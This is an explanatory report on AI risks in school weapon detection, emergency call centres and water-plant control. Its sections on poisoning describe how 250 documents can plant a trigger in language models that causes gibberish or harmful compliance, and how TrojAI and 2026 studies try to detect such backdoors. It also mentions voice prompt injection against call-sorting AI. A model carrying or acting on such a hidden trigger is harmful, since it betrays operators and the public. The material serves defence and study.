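The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said its system had responded as designed. School officials also said at first that the system had worked as intended. The police told The Baltimore Banner that officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had. Each reply is a reasonable defence of one part of the process, since the software is meant to pass doubtful cases to people and officers can't ignore a report of an armed person. But the cancellation didn't reach everyone who had the alert, and none of the replies addresses that failure. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that very bad outcomes involve "multiple failure points".

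It is still unclear why the model raised the alert. A company spokesperson cited how the bag was lit and other problems with the image. The inspector attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip. The two explanations call for different corrections, and outsiders cannot tell which is right.

The student is Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector found no bias, reasoning that the software considers moving objects and ignores race and gender. That is weak evidence, because a model that never receives race as an input can still make more mistakes with dark skin, for example if its training pictures showed few dark hands holding everyday objects. Testing for this would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported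 a group of white students, which is a question about people and can't be answered by testing the software.

The inspector recommended that the schools reconsider how many people receive alerts, have everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that all recipients see the same display, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The schools had told investigators that administrators received in-person training before the system went live, but they could not supply attendance records. They accepted the recommendations and said they had retrained all administrators and police partners in November. They also told administrators to take concerns directly to the head of school safety or the head of schools.

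Training and reminders help, but they rely on people remembering the procedure while frightened. Changing the display and the list of recipients should have a more lasting effect. The false alarms continued. Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County* (2025), which relays a local television report, describes an Omnilert alert that brought police to another of the county's schools in November 2025. Staff moved the students while officers searched, and the officers found no weapon.

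Maryland has begun a two-year study of how its public middle and high schools detect weapons and report them to police. In the first year, which ended in December 2025, officials documented which systems the schools use, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025). State law protects details about individual schools and school systems, so the published reports will leave them out, but the state could still publish combined error rates.

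### What AI does in emergency call centres

US call centres can use AI to transcribe, translate and rank calls, and to direct callers to other services, which leaves staff free for emergencies (CISA, 2025).

A transcript can reverse the meaning of a call if the model gets one word wrong, as when "he hasn't got a gun" becomes "he has got a gun". The call-taker can catch the error by listening to the caller. When the caller speaks another language, the call-taker may have only the translation, so a human interpreter should join any such call on which an armed response depends.

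Sorting calls is riskier because a mistake may mean that no person hears the call. Suppose a centre's non-emergency line receives 500 calls a day, and ten are emergencies from people who underestimated the problem or dialled the wrong number. If the AI misses 5% of those, one emergency goes without a prompt response every two days, or about 180 a year. The AI's overall accuracy could still be 99.9%, because nearly all the other calls are easy to sort, so a buyer who asks only about accuracy would not learn about the missed emergencies.

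The main argument for AI in call centres is the shortage of staff, which can leave calls unanswered. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, tells call centre directors that AI is a "present-day necessity" and urges them to act quickly. Greg Holcomb, who chairs a joint working group of two public-safety communications bodies, is more cautious. He describes AI as a decision-support tool for staff and thinks centres need to evaluate its security and resilience before relying on it. The two positions are compatible if AI handles tasks where mistakes are easy to correct, such as answering questions about parking, and a person decides whether a possible emergency gets a response.

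The United States has no settled rules on how far people must stay involved. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, asked its advisory council on the security and reliability of communications networks how to promote sound uses of AI in 911 and public alerting while preventing harm to emergency networks (*CSRIC IX Tasks and Working Groups*, 2024). The FCC scheduled the council's vote on a report of best practices for 24 March 2026 (FCC, 2026), but these practices do not bind call centres because the council can only advise. The profession is also writing its own standard. APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* describes a working group that will cover operations, training, cybersecurity and legal questions. European Union law, by contrast, classes AI that evaluates emergency calls as high-risk.

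### Forged voices and false locations

False emergency calls predate AI. In "swatting", a caller reports an invented violent crime to send armed police to someone's home. Speech-generating software makes swatting easier because it disguises the caller and lets one person place many calls at once. An attacker rarely needs to imitate a particular person, since call-takers do not know their callers' voices.

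Software that detects synthetic speech has the same problem as the weapon detector. Suppose a centre takes 1,000 emergency calls a day and receives one forged call a month. A detector that catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls would flag about 300 genuine calls a month, or more than 300 for every forgery it caught. Some of those callers might be people with disabilities who speak through a device. A flag can therefore justify asking the caller another question, but it never justifies hanging up.

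Calling back is a better check. US telephone companies generally have to send a callback number and a location with each 911 call. If an attacker has falsified the number, a call-taker who rings it will reach its real owner or nobody. But the companies must also connect 911 calls from mobile phones without a service contract, and call-takers may be unable to ring these back, so a failed callback is a reason for caution but does not prove that the call is false.

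The call-taker can also compare the address the caller gives with the location the network reports. A large difference may mean that the call is a hoax, or that a parent is calling about a child in another city. Location data can also be wrong or forged, for instance when someone nearby is spoofing satellite navigation. The FCC's *Modernizing the 911 Framework* (2026), a draft inquiry, notes that call centres increasingly receive emergency data from apps and devices outside the traditional call path, where existing 911 rules may not apply. A centre should therefore record where each location came from, so that staff don't mistake two copies of one false report for independent confirmation.

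Cars, watches and home alarms can now detect an apparent emergency and send an alert without a caller, in some cases directly to the call centre. According to the FCC's draft, these alerts can save people who are unable to call, but false ones can take up a lot of staff time. Some devices contact a monitoring company first, which can filter out mistakes, but this step adds a delay.

### Floods of calls

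An attacker can also block real emergency calls by making more false calls than the staff can answer. Suppose ten call-takers each spend three minutes on a call. Together they have 600 minutes of working time per hour, and the usual 120 calls use 360 of them. An attacker who adds 120 false calls an hour raises the demand to 720 minutes. The queue then grows by 40 calls an hour, and after the first hour a new caller waits 12 minutes.

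The centre does not have to reject any calls to recover. If staff can recognise and end a false call in 30 seconds, the demand falls to

120 × 3 + 120 × 0.5 = 420 minutes

If an emergency call centre has 600 minutes of call-taker time an hour and genuine calls take up 360, it has 240 minutes to spare. An attacker can use up that time with 80 false calls an hour if each lasts three minutes, or 480 if each lasts 30 seconds. Beyond that point, the centre has to send calls to neighbouring centres or let an AI answer first.

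Real events can also cause floods of calls, as when dozens of drivers report the same crash. *How Emergency Communications Leaders are Thinking About AI* (Walsh, 2026) discusses using AI to handle these duplicate calls, though Walsh works for AT&T, which sells 911 services. The AI may mistakenly group a different emergency with the crash, such as a heart attack on the same road. An attacker could also report a false crash near a planned robbery so that the AI treats calls about the robbery as duplicates. The AI should therefore ask every caller whether they are reporting anything else, and pass the call to a person if the caller says yes, answers unclearly or doesn't answer. It should also be unable to end calls, because a caller could attempt prompt injection by voice.

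Attackers can do similar damage by disabling a centre's computers. MS-ISAC and Public Safety Threat Alliance (2025) track attacks on US dispatch, radio and 911 call-handling systems, with examples as recent as 2025.

### What a buyer should demand

Buyers should test a system at their own site before signing a contract. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) advises agencies to require rigorous, independent validation instead of relying on vendors' claims, especially where an error could lead to a wrongful detention. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (2024), which advised the US government, published a method for field-testing police AI. The method covers how to identify and measure risks, but not how to manage them.

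Testers first run a weapon detector for several weeks with its alerts going only to them, and count the false ones. This period should include dark evenings, sports practice and rehearsals with stage props. They then carry replica weapons past the cameras while the building is closed and the police know about the exercise. A detector that caught only 90% of weapons would have less than a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row, so 29 trials without a miss are reasonable evidence of a higher detection rate under those conditions. For a call-sorting model, testers need recordings of local calls, including whispering callers, poor lines and the languages people speak in the area. They should report missed emergencies separately from overall accuracy.

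The contract should require the vendor and the buyer to publish error rates in units that people can use. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras in Baltimore County's schools. If each camera raised one false alarm a year, the schools would have about 26 a day. A useful public record would give the number of alerts, cancellations, police responses and weapons found each month, since a low error rate per image can still lead to many police responses.

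Before sending armed officers, the centre should have a second source that does not depend on the first picture, such as a live view from another camera or a staff member who can look from a safe place. The strongest objection is that people could die in a real shooting while the centre waits. At Kenwood, the first review took about two minutes. In an actual shooting, people would probably hear shots and call within that time, and their calls would serve as the second source. The buyer can also set a time limit, after which the centre sends officers while the checks continue. Those officers should have the picture and know that they are responding to an unconfirmed AI alert. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert that falsely identified* describes the Kenwood officers doubting the alert after they had detained the student. They might have doubted it on the way if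 they had seen the picture and known that the alert was unconfirmed.

A cancellation has to replace the alert wherever the alert appears. If a recipient opens an old link, the screen should show "cancelled" across the picture, even when the picture is enlarged. The police dispatcher needs the same live record and should check it before sending anyone and again while officers are travelling. At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, which was enough time for a dispatcher with that record to call the officers back. The buyer can test this with regular drills that measure how long the last recipient takes to acknowledge a cancellation.

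The buyer also needs a written plan for overload. When alerts or calls arrive faster than staff can handle them, the system should rank them without dropping any, and a person must answer each one within a set maximum wait. Neighbouring centres should agree in advance to take the overflow. Staff should rehearse the plan with the AI switched off, since an attacker may disable it before starting the flood.

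## Protecting the model, its data and its host from compromise

An attacker could compromise a model itself, such as the water plant's dosing model, at any stage from collecting its training data to running it on a host machine. A toy gun or a forged emergency call, by contrast, leaves the model unaltered.

| Stage | What an attacker can alter | How it might show | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
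| Operating records | Stored readings and laboratory results | Records disagree with the laboratory's notebooks | Protected copies, spot checks, a separate test set |
| Training or purchase | The model's behaviour when a trigger appears | Ordinary tests rarely show it | Backdoor tests, limits on the output |
| Storage and delivery | The model file or its settings | The file's digital fingerprint changes | Signatures, a check before loading |
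| Running device | Parameters in memory, or the software that loads them | A wrong answer to a fixed test input | Error-correcting memory, repeated checks |
| Vendor connection | Anything the vendor's account can reach | Sessions at odd times, unexplained changes | A monitored entry point, time limits, one-way data |

### Poisoned operating data

An attacker can poison a plant's archive without access to it, because the archive stores whatever the sensors report. If nobody notices an attack on the sensors, the archive records the false readings as normal operation, and the next model learns from them.

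Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data Contamination*, measured how much this harms attack-detection models. They trained 11 anomaly detectors on normal records from SWaT, the small research water plant, after adding attack records labelled as normal, equal to between 1% and 10% of the clean records. The table shows four of the detectors' scores on clean test data. Scores are out of 1 and penalise both missed attacks and false alarms.

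| Detector | How it judges a reading | Score after clean training | Lowest score after contamination | Attacks missed after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | Tries to reproduce a sequence of readings | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Nearest neighbours | Measures the distance to similar training examples | 0.85 | 0.20 | 23% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Compares it with a few broad patterns in the data | 0.81 | 0.77 | 31% |
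| Isolation forest | Counts how many random splits separate it from the rest | 0.73 | 0.73 | 42% |

Contaminating 1% of the training data cut the autoencoder's score to 0.44 and the nearest-neighbour score to 0.34. In a one-year archive, 1% is less than four days. A nearest-neighbour detector accepts any reading close to its training examples, so a few stored attack readings can make a similar attack look normal. PCA summarises the whole archive, so a few days of false records barely change the summary.

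The steadier detectors also miss more attacks even without poisoning. Ozbek and colleagues think PCA and another simple method, the support vector machine, offer the best balance between steadiness and detection. The added records came from the same set of attacks as the test records, so the results show that poisoning can hide a repeat of a known attack, but not that it would hide a new kind.

The dosing model has a different task but learns from the same sort of archive. Staff can check a random sample of its records against the laboratory's own notebooks. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 299 will probably include at least one:

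1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 0.95

If only 0.1% are false, the sample has to be about ten times as large. The check also assumes that the attacker cannot change the notebooks.

Samuel Prescott, a product manager at the automation company Emerson, suggests another check in Control Design's *OT edge defense-in-depth can secure AI models against cyber attacks* (2025). A second model looks for suspicious values in the new data before retraining, and engineers then test the retrained model on both good and bad samples. But a second model that learned from the same archive may have learned the same false relationship, so the plant needs a test set that staff have verified by hand and that the training server cannot change.

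### How few samples are enough

Nobody can check the training text of a large language model by hand, and an attacker needs to tamper with very little of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the figure of 250 documents. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed immediately by gibberish.

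The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which would be about 155,000 documents for the largest model.

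In fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and similar-looking phrases did not trigger it. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

These models are small by current standards, and staff would soon notice an assistant that wrote gibberish. But the result means that the common assurance that training data is, say, 99.99% clean does almost nothing to rule out a backdoor. Spot checks don't help much either. If the largest model's training text consisted of 260 million documents, a random sample would need about 3 million of them for a 95% chance of including one of the 250 poisoned ones.

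### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A plant that buys or downloads a model can rarely inspect the training data, so it has to examine the model itself. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a programme on this problem called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods that came out of the programme.

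Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the model's parameters, or weights, without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has clean ones for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions. Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem because these models accept too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase. A suspicious result does not prove sabotage, because ordinary models also pick up false shortcuts from their data that attackers can exploit in the same way.

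Backdoors leave traces in a model's internal activity. In one TrojAI study, researchers took 40 language models with known backdoors and recorded their average internal activity on inputs with and without the trigger. They used the difference between the two averages as a simple test for new inputs. The test's mean score was 0.935, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.998 when the model had learned to give the attacker's text straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when the text could come anywhere later. However, the researchers needed examples of the trigger to build the test, which a buyer does not have.

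Studies published in 2026 tried to do without the trigger, with mixed results:

- *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of clean models. The method flagged every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models, because their makers had trained them at a different speed. A correction removed both false alarms. Even so, six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in six, the true rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.
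- *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind an existing scanner, which lets a model write freely and waits for it to reveal a memorised trigger. Only one of 512 outputs had anything to do with the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it.
- *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each model's answers back to it as new questions. This found a trigger in 2.16% of attempts across six models, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Neither method found anything in one of the six.
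- *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) looks for triggered inputs while the model is in use. On a trigger that depended on context, two common detectors did little better than guessing, while the paper's new method was nearly perfect.

A buyer testing a model with the feedback method, which succeeded in 2.16% of attempts, would need about 137 attempts for a 95% chance of finding a backdoor. The method also gave false hits on clean models in 0.17% of attempts, so 137 attempts on a clean model would produce at least one false hit about a fifth of the time. More attempts may not help with a model like the one in which the method found nothing.

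A dosing model is much easier to search for backdoors than a language model because it has so few inputs. With four readings and 50 values for each, there are 50⁴ = 6.25 million combinations, and an ordinary computer can run a small model on all of them. Engineers can then look for cases where a small change in the readings makes the dose jump. This search could still miss a trigger that falls between the tested values or depends on a sequence of past readings. If engineers find a backdoor, they probably can't remove it completely, since Reese and colleagues consider removal unsolved too.

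### Signing and verified loading

Even a sound model is dangerous if someone replaces or edits its file. The defence starts with a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. With a good algorithm, nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one. Signing and verified loading use hashes as follows:

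1. The maker calculates a hash for every file the model needs, including the settings that scale its inputs.
2. The maker signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge it.
3. The plant gets the public key by a separate route, such as with the signed contract, so that an attacker who replaces the download cannot also replace the key.
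4. When the files arrive, the plant checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. It does this before opening any file, because some model formats can carry program code that runs on opening.
5. Staff test the model and store the approved hashes in a protected part of the machine or on another trusted device.
6. Every time the model starts, the loading software recalculates the hashes. If any differs from the approved list, the model does not load and the plant switches to its fixed dose.

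Prescott recommends the comparison at every start for models that run on plant equipment. The comparison has to cover more than the weights, because an attacker could also change a settings file. If that file tells the software to divide the ultraviolet reading by 50, changing the number to 100 makes every river look half as murky as it is, while the weights and their hash stay the same. The approved list also blocks old versions that have a known flaw but still carry a valid signature.

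An attacker who controls the machine can make it skip the check. To prevent this, some computers verify their own software as they start. Code built into the hardware checks the first program, which checks the next, and so on up to the software that loads the model.

A valid signature proves that the file is the one the maker released. It doesn't prove that the model is sound, because the maker may have trained it on poisoned data before signing it. The plant has the same problem every spring, when it retrains the model itself. If the signing key is on the training server, an attacker who takes over that server can sign anything. A person should therefore sign the new model on a separate machine after it passes its tests.

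For messages between devices, CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) generally prioritizes signing over encryption, and notes that most OT networks have neither. One reason is that an expired certificate may make encrypted messages unreadable and halt the process, while signed plaintext messages still get through. Likewise, an expired certificate should block a new model but not stop the approved one in the middle of a shift.

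### Faults in memory

The check at startup covers the file on disk, but the model runs from a copy in memory, which can change later. Failing hardware or a stray particle can flip a single bit. An attacker who can run a program on the same machine can sometimes flip bits deliberately by reading nearby memory cells very rapidly.

The damage depends on which bit flips. Computers often store a weight as 32 bits, some of which set its size and others its finer digits. If the weight is 0.5, flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which has no practical effect. Flipping the highest size bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably make the model's output absurd. Fixed limits can easily catch an absurd dose, but a moderate change is more dangerous because the dose may still look plausible.

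Error-correcting memory repairs most single flipped bits, although an attacker may flip several at once. The plant can also recalculate the hash of the weights in memory before each hourly dose, which takes a fraction of a second for a small model. It can also give the model a fixed set of readings with a known answer. This tests the whole calculation, including the processor, but can miss a changed weight that affects only other readings.

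### What a bill of materials can list

When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used model, an operator has to find out which of its products contain that model. A bill of materials, which lists a product's components, is meant to show this. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July with partner agencies in several countries, sets out what the list should contain for any software. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, it replaces a 2021 US document and also covers AI software. ASD's ACSC (2026) notes that AI systems may need additional elements.

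In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of such elements in seven groups. They cover the bill itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the software and hardware it runs on, its security measures, and measurements of its security and performance. For each model, the bill should list the maker, version, hash, training methods, known limitations and any earlier model it was developed from. For each dataset, it should include a hash and describe where the data came from and how it was processed.

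The record of earlier models is especially useful. Suppose researchers find a backdoor in a free model that a vendor had adapted into the fault detector in the plant's pump controller. A search for the original file would find nothing because the vendor's product has a different name and hash, but the bill would show that the product was adapted from that model.

A bill of materials can list only what its author knows, so it omits any backdoor that nobody has found. It can give the hash of the plant's archive, but if the archive already contained false records, the hash identifies the poisoned version. The G7 group's list is voluntary, and the group lets authors mark a model's hash as unknown if they have no access to the file. According to CISA's zero-trust guidance, older OT products rarely come with a bill of materials.

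The G7 group also considered including an AI system's level of autonomy in the bill of materials, which would help operators judge the harm from a compromise. It left this out, partly because countries may handle it differently, for example through safety requirements. Operators therefore still have to record each component's authority in their own inventories. The group concludes that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and has to feed into other tools, such as scanners for known vulnerabilities.

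### Vendor connections and one-way data

A vendor may want a permanent connection to the plant to update its model or collect data, and an attacker who breaks into the vendor can use that connection. According to CISA's zero-trust guidance, attackers have already tampered with trusted vendors' software updates and exploited unrestricted remote access. In *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, MeriTalk quotes Mischa Beckett of the contractor GDIT as saying that attacks on water systems across the US Midwest in the summer of 2026 were attributed to Iran.

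If an AI system only needs to receive data from a plant, the plant can block traffic in the other direction. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no lasting access to the OT network, and they also suggest one-way transfers through audited storage areas. The strictest version uses a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. It might have a light source on the plant's side of an optical cable and only a light detector on the other. The plant could send copies of its pump readings through the diode to a vendor's maintenance predictor, and a planner would act on the forecast. Even if an attacker took over the predictor completely, they could not send commands back through the diode.

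With one-way transfer, the sender gets no confirmation, so lost data may go unnoticed unless the receiver checks for gaps. The exported data can still be stolen. Updates have to come in by another route, often a USB stick, and CISA regards removable media as a significant way for attackers to get into isolated systems. One-way transfer also doesn't suit the dosing model, because its output has to reach the pump. That model belongs inside the plant, and CISA and ASD's ACSC advise asking vendors whether their products can run on site without continuous internet access.

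When a vendor needs remote access, CISA recommends a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only entry point. The vendor's technician proves their identity in two ways and gets access only for an agreed maintenance period, while the system records the session. At the event where Beckett spoke, Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate advised assuming that contractors' devices are already compromised. He wants the intermediary system to enter passwords without revealing them to the contractor, and staff to be able to end a session immediately.

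These measures follow the principle of zero trust, under which nobody gets access just because they are already on the network. The defender assumes that an attacker is inside and checks each user, device and connection. In its April 2026 guidance, published with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, CISA warns against copying security controls from office systems unchanged, since a control that blocks an urgent command can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Operators therefore need documented emergency accounts.

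CISA suggests setting separate permissions to read or change individual data points in a controller, which suits AI components particularly well. The machine that runs the dosing model could then change the requested dose but not the limits of 2.0 and 3.5 milligrams per litre.

The National Security Agency followed on 8 October 2026 with its own guidance, mainly for military networks and defence contractors. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the announcement set no deadline and that the agency acknowledged older equipment may not support the controls common in offices. According to ExecutiveGov, the agency warned that adding AI to OT creates new risks and new ways to attack, and that attackers use AI to find targets and develop attacks faster.

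### Whether network zones are enough

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that plants following IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, "should have little risk from embedded AI". Under these standards, operators divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs. The zones are connected only through controlled paths called conduits, which carry only the traffic the operator has explicitly allowed. If an AI component tries to make a connection the operator hasn't allowed, Reynolds argues, the zone boundary blocks it.

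CISA and ASD's ACSC list risks that come with the AI itself, including poisoned data, prompt injection and decisions that nobody can explain, though they do not dispute the value of separating networks. An attack that uses only permitted data tests both the value of that separation and the seriousness of these risks.

Suppose the river is murky and the true chlorine demand is 2.5 milligrams per litre. The plant doses 3.5, so the true residual is 1.0. An attacker has tampered with the residual analyser so that it reads 0.8 too high whenever the water is murky. The archive works out the demand by subtracting the residual from the dose:

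recorded demand = 3.5 − 1.8 = 1.7

In spring, the plant retrains its model on these records. The next time the river is equally murky, the new model estimates the demand at 1.7 and sets a dose of 2.7, which leaves a true residual of only 0.2.

Every message in this attack uses a path that the operator allowed. The analyser is permitted to write to the archive, the training server to read it, and the model to send a dose to the controller. IEC 62443 also calls for control systems to validate their inputs, but validation would not reject 1.8 because it is a possible reading. The new model's signature is valid, its bill of materials lists the correct hash of the archive, and its dose of 2.7 is within the controller's limits.

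Reynolds is right about a different attack, in which a vendor's component contains hidden software that tries to contact an outside server or another controller. Correctly configured zones will stop this, but CISA cautions that operators sometimes misconfigure the boundaries or allow too much through them. Zones also make the poisoning harder, because the attacker has to reach the analyser, not just any computer on the network. However, they control which devices may communicate and do not check whether a permitted measurement is true.

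The joint guidance identifies the problem better. It names data poisoning and calls for a data integrity programme, anomaly detection and regular validation of models, but it does not explain how to recognise a poisoned archive. An anomaly detector trained on that archive would classify the false readings as normal, and a validation test that used the same records would also miss them.

An independent measurement would expose the attack. A technician who tests a water sample by hand on a murky day will get 1.0 while the analyser shows 1.8, and can correct the records before the plant retrains the model. A hand test done only after the retraining will still reveal the attack, because it will find 0.2 where the target is 1.0.

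## Certifying a component that was trained, not specified

Certification is meant to show that a component is safe enough to use, which a valid signature cannot do. The current edition of the general standard, IEC 61508, dates from 2010 and is based on the assumption that engineers decide what a safety function should do before they build it. A trained model can easily satisfy some of the standard's steps but cannot satisfy others as written.

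### From a hazard to a tested requirement

Certification starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what can go wrong and decide how often they can tolerate it. Suppose the water plant will tolerate one dangerous overdose reaching customers in 1,000 years, and the dosing model sets a dangerously high dose 0.5 times a year. The interlock has to make up the difference:

tolerable chance that the interlock fails = 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002

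This chance determines the safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades of reliability for a safety function. IEC 61508 has one scale for functions that a process needs at most once a year, such as this interlock, and another for functions it needs more often or continuously.

| SIL | Chance of failure each time, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
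|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A maximum failure probability of 0.002 per demand requires SIL 2. An interlock that fails once in every 100 demands, like the one in the earlier calculation, would reach only SIL 1.

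Engineers can use records of similar parts to estimate how often a relay or valve will fail. Software doesn't wear out, and a programming mistake causes the same failure whenever the same conditions return. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) calls this a systematic failure, which only a change in the product's design, manufacture or use can eliminate. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes how developers must work, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs), rather than requiring them to measure how often their software fails.

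Developers write down each safety requirement and link it to a part of the design, to the code and to tests. For the interlock, the requirement to stop the pump within ten seconds if chlorine exceeds 4 milligrams per litre leads to one comparison, one timer and a set of tests just above and below 4. An assessor can follow these links in both directions to find requirements that have no test and code that no requirement calls for. The standard also lists methods, such as code reviews and particular kinds of test, and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each SIL.

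### Where a trained model does not fit

The plant's interlock does not protect against too little chlorine, so suppose the owners want to certify the dosing model itself as the safeguard against underdosing. The hazard analysis and the rules for hardware work as before. The rules for software also work for the code that runs the model, because engineers wrote it to a specification, but they are hard to apply to the model's parameters, which came from training.

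A developer can write down that the dose must cover the demand and leave a residual of 1.0, but cannot link this requirement to any part of the model, because every parameter may affect every dose. A reviewer cannot find a wrong parameter by reading through the model the way they can find a wrong comparison by reading the interlock's code.

Code coverage doesn't show how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. With conventional software, testers record which branches of the code their tests have run, and a branch that never ran shows them a case they missed. In a typical neural network, processing one set of readings runs nearly all of the code, so coverage is nearly complete after a single test. The model may still be wrong about every river condition that nobody has tried.

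The 2010 edition gives little guidance on AI. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's engineering blog, summarises the edition's position as neutral on AI at SIL 1 and against it at higher levels. The standard's entry covers only AI that corrects faults, so it is narrower than this summary suggests. Even where the entry says "not recommended", a developer can still justify using AI to the assessor. ISO/IEC note that some other functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to the railway software standard that would give examples of AI in areas that are not critical to safety.

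### How much testing a failure rate requires

If nobody can trace requirements through a model, the obvious alternative is to test it until its failure rate is known. Suppose it fails in each independent trial with probability *p*. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true probability is below *p*, testers need a run of successes so long that it would happen at most 5% of the time otherwise:

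(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a failure probability is below one in 1,000, the limit for SIL 3 on the first scale. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total. This is practical for an interlock because engineers can trigger it on a test bench every five minutes and finish 3,000 trials in under 11 days.

The dosing model works continuously, so the hourly scale applies. SIL 3 requires a rate below one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Showing that a model meets this limit takes 30 million hours of failure-free testing, or about 3,400 years. Even SIL 1 takes 34 years. A thousand plants running the same model could collect 30 million hours in less than four years, but only if nobody changed the model during that time, and the invented plant retrains its model every spring. A year without a failure shows only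 that the rate is below about one in 2,900 hours, which is 34 times the limit for SIL 1.

Replaying old records through the model is much faster, but it adds less evidence than one might expect from the number of records. Ten years of hourly readings make 87,600 test cases, but these are not independent, because the river changes little from one hour to the next. If the river floods on three days a year, the archive contains 30 flood days. Even if the model handles all 30 correctly, that shows only that it fails on fewer than about one flood day in ten.

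### How an attacker invalidates the figure

The calculation also assumes that the test cases are random draws from the conditions the component will meet in use, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Suppose the model is dangerously wrong for one combination of readings in a million. Then 3,000 random tests would have a 99.7% chance of missing all of these combinations, and the testers would correctly conclude that the failure probability is below one in 1,000. But an attacker who finds one of these combinations and can feed it to the model will make it fail every time.

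If an attacker controls the inputs on a share *a* of occasions, and the attack then works with probability *q*, the overall figure is

chance of failure = (1 − *a*) × *p* + *a* × *q*

If a component has a one-in-a-million chance of failing under random conditions (*p*), a one-in-1,000 chance of being attacked (*a*) and a 0.9 chance of failing when attacked (*q*), its overall chance of failure is about 0.0009, or 900 times *p*. Random testing measures only *p*. Security testers can estimate *q* for the attacks they know, but a new attack may work far more often, and *a* can rise from zero to one when someone decides to attack the plant. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the same gap between how a model behaves on data from the original population and how it behaves on altered inputs.

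Attacks can also make the interlock's grade too low. The plant chose SIL 2 because it expected to need the interlock once every two years. Even if the interlock works as certified, an attacker who forces a dangerous dose every month raises the rate of harm to 12 × 0.002 = 0.024 a year, or once in 42 years instead of once in 1,000.

### Sorting AI by its role

TR 5469 is guidance, so developers cannot certify a product against it, but it provides the vocabulary for the standards now in preparation. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. It assigns each use a level based on its effect on safety. The examples in the table come from the water plant.

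| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety function | A model replaces the interlock's fixed limit |
| B | Helps engineers develop the safety function | A language model drafts the interlock's code |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The dosing model, whose errors determine how often the plant needs the interlock |
| D | Is outside it and separated well enough to have no effect | A forecast of next year's chlorine purchases |

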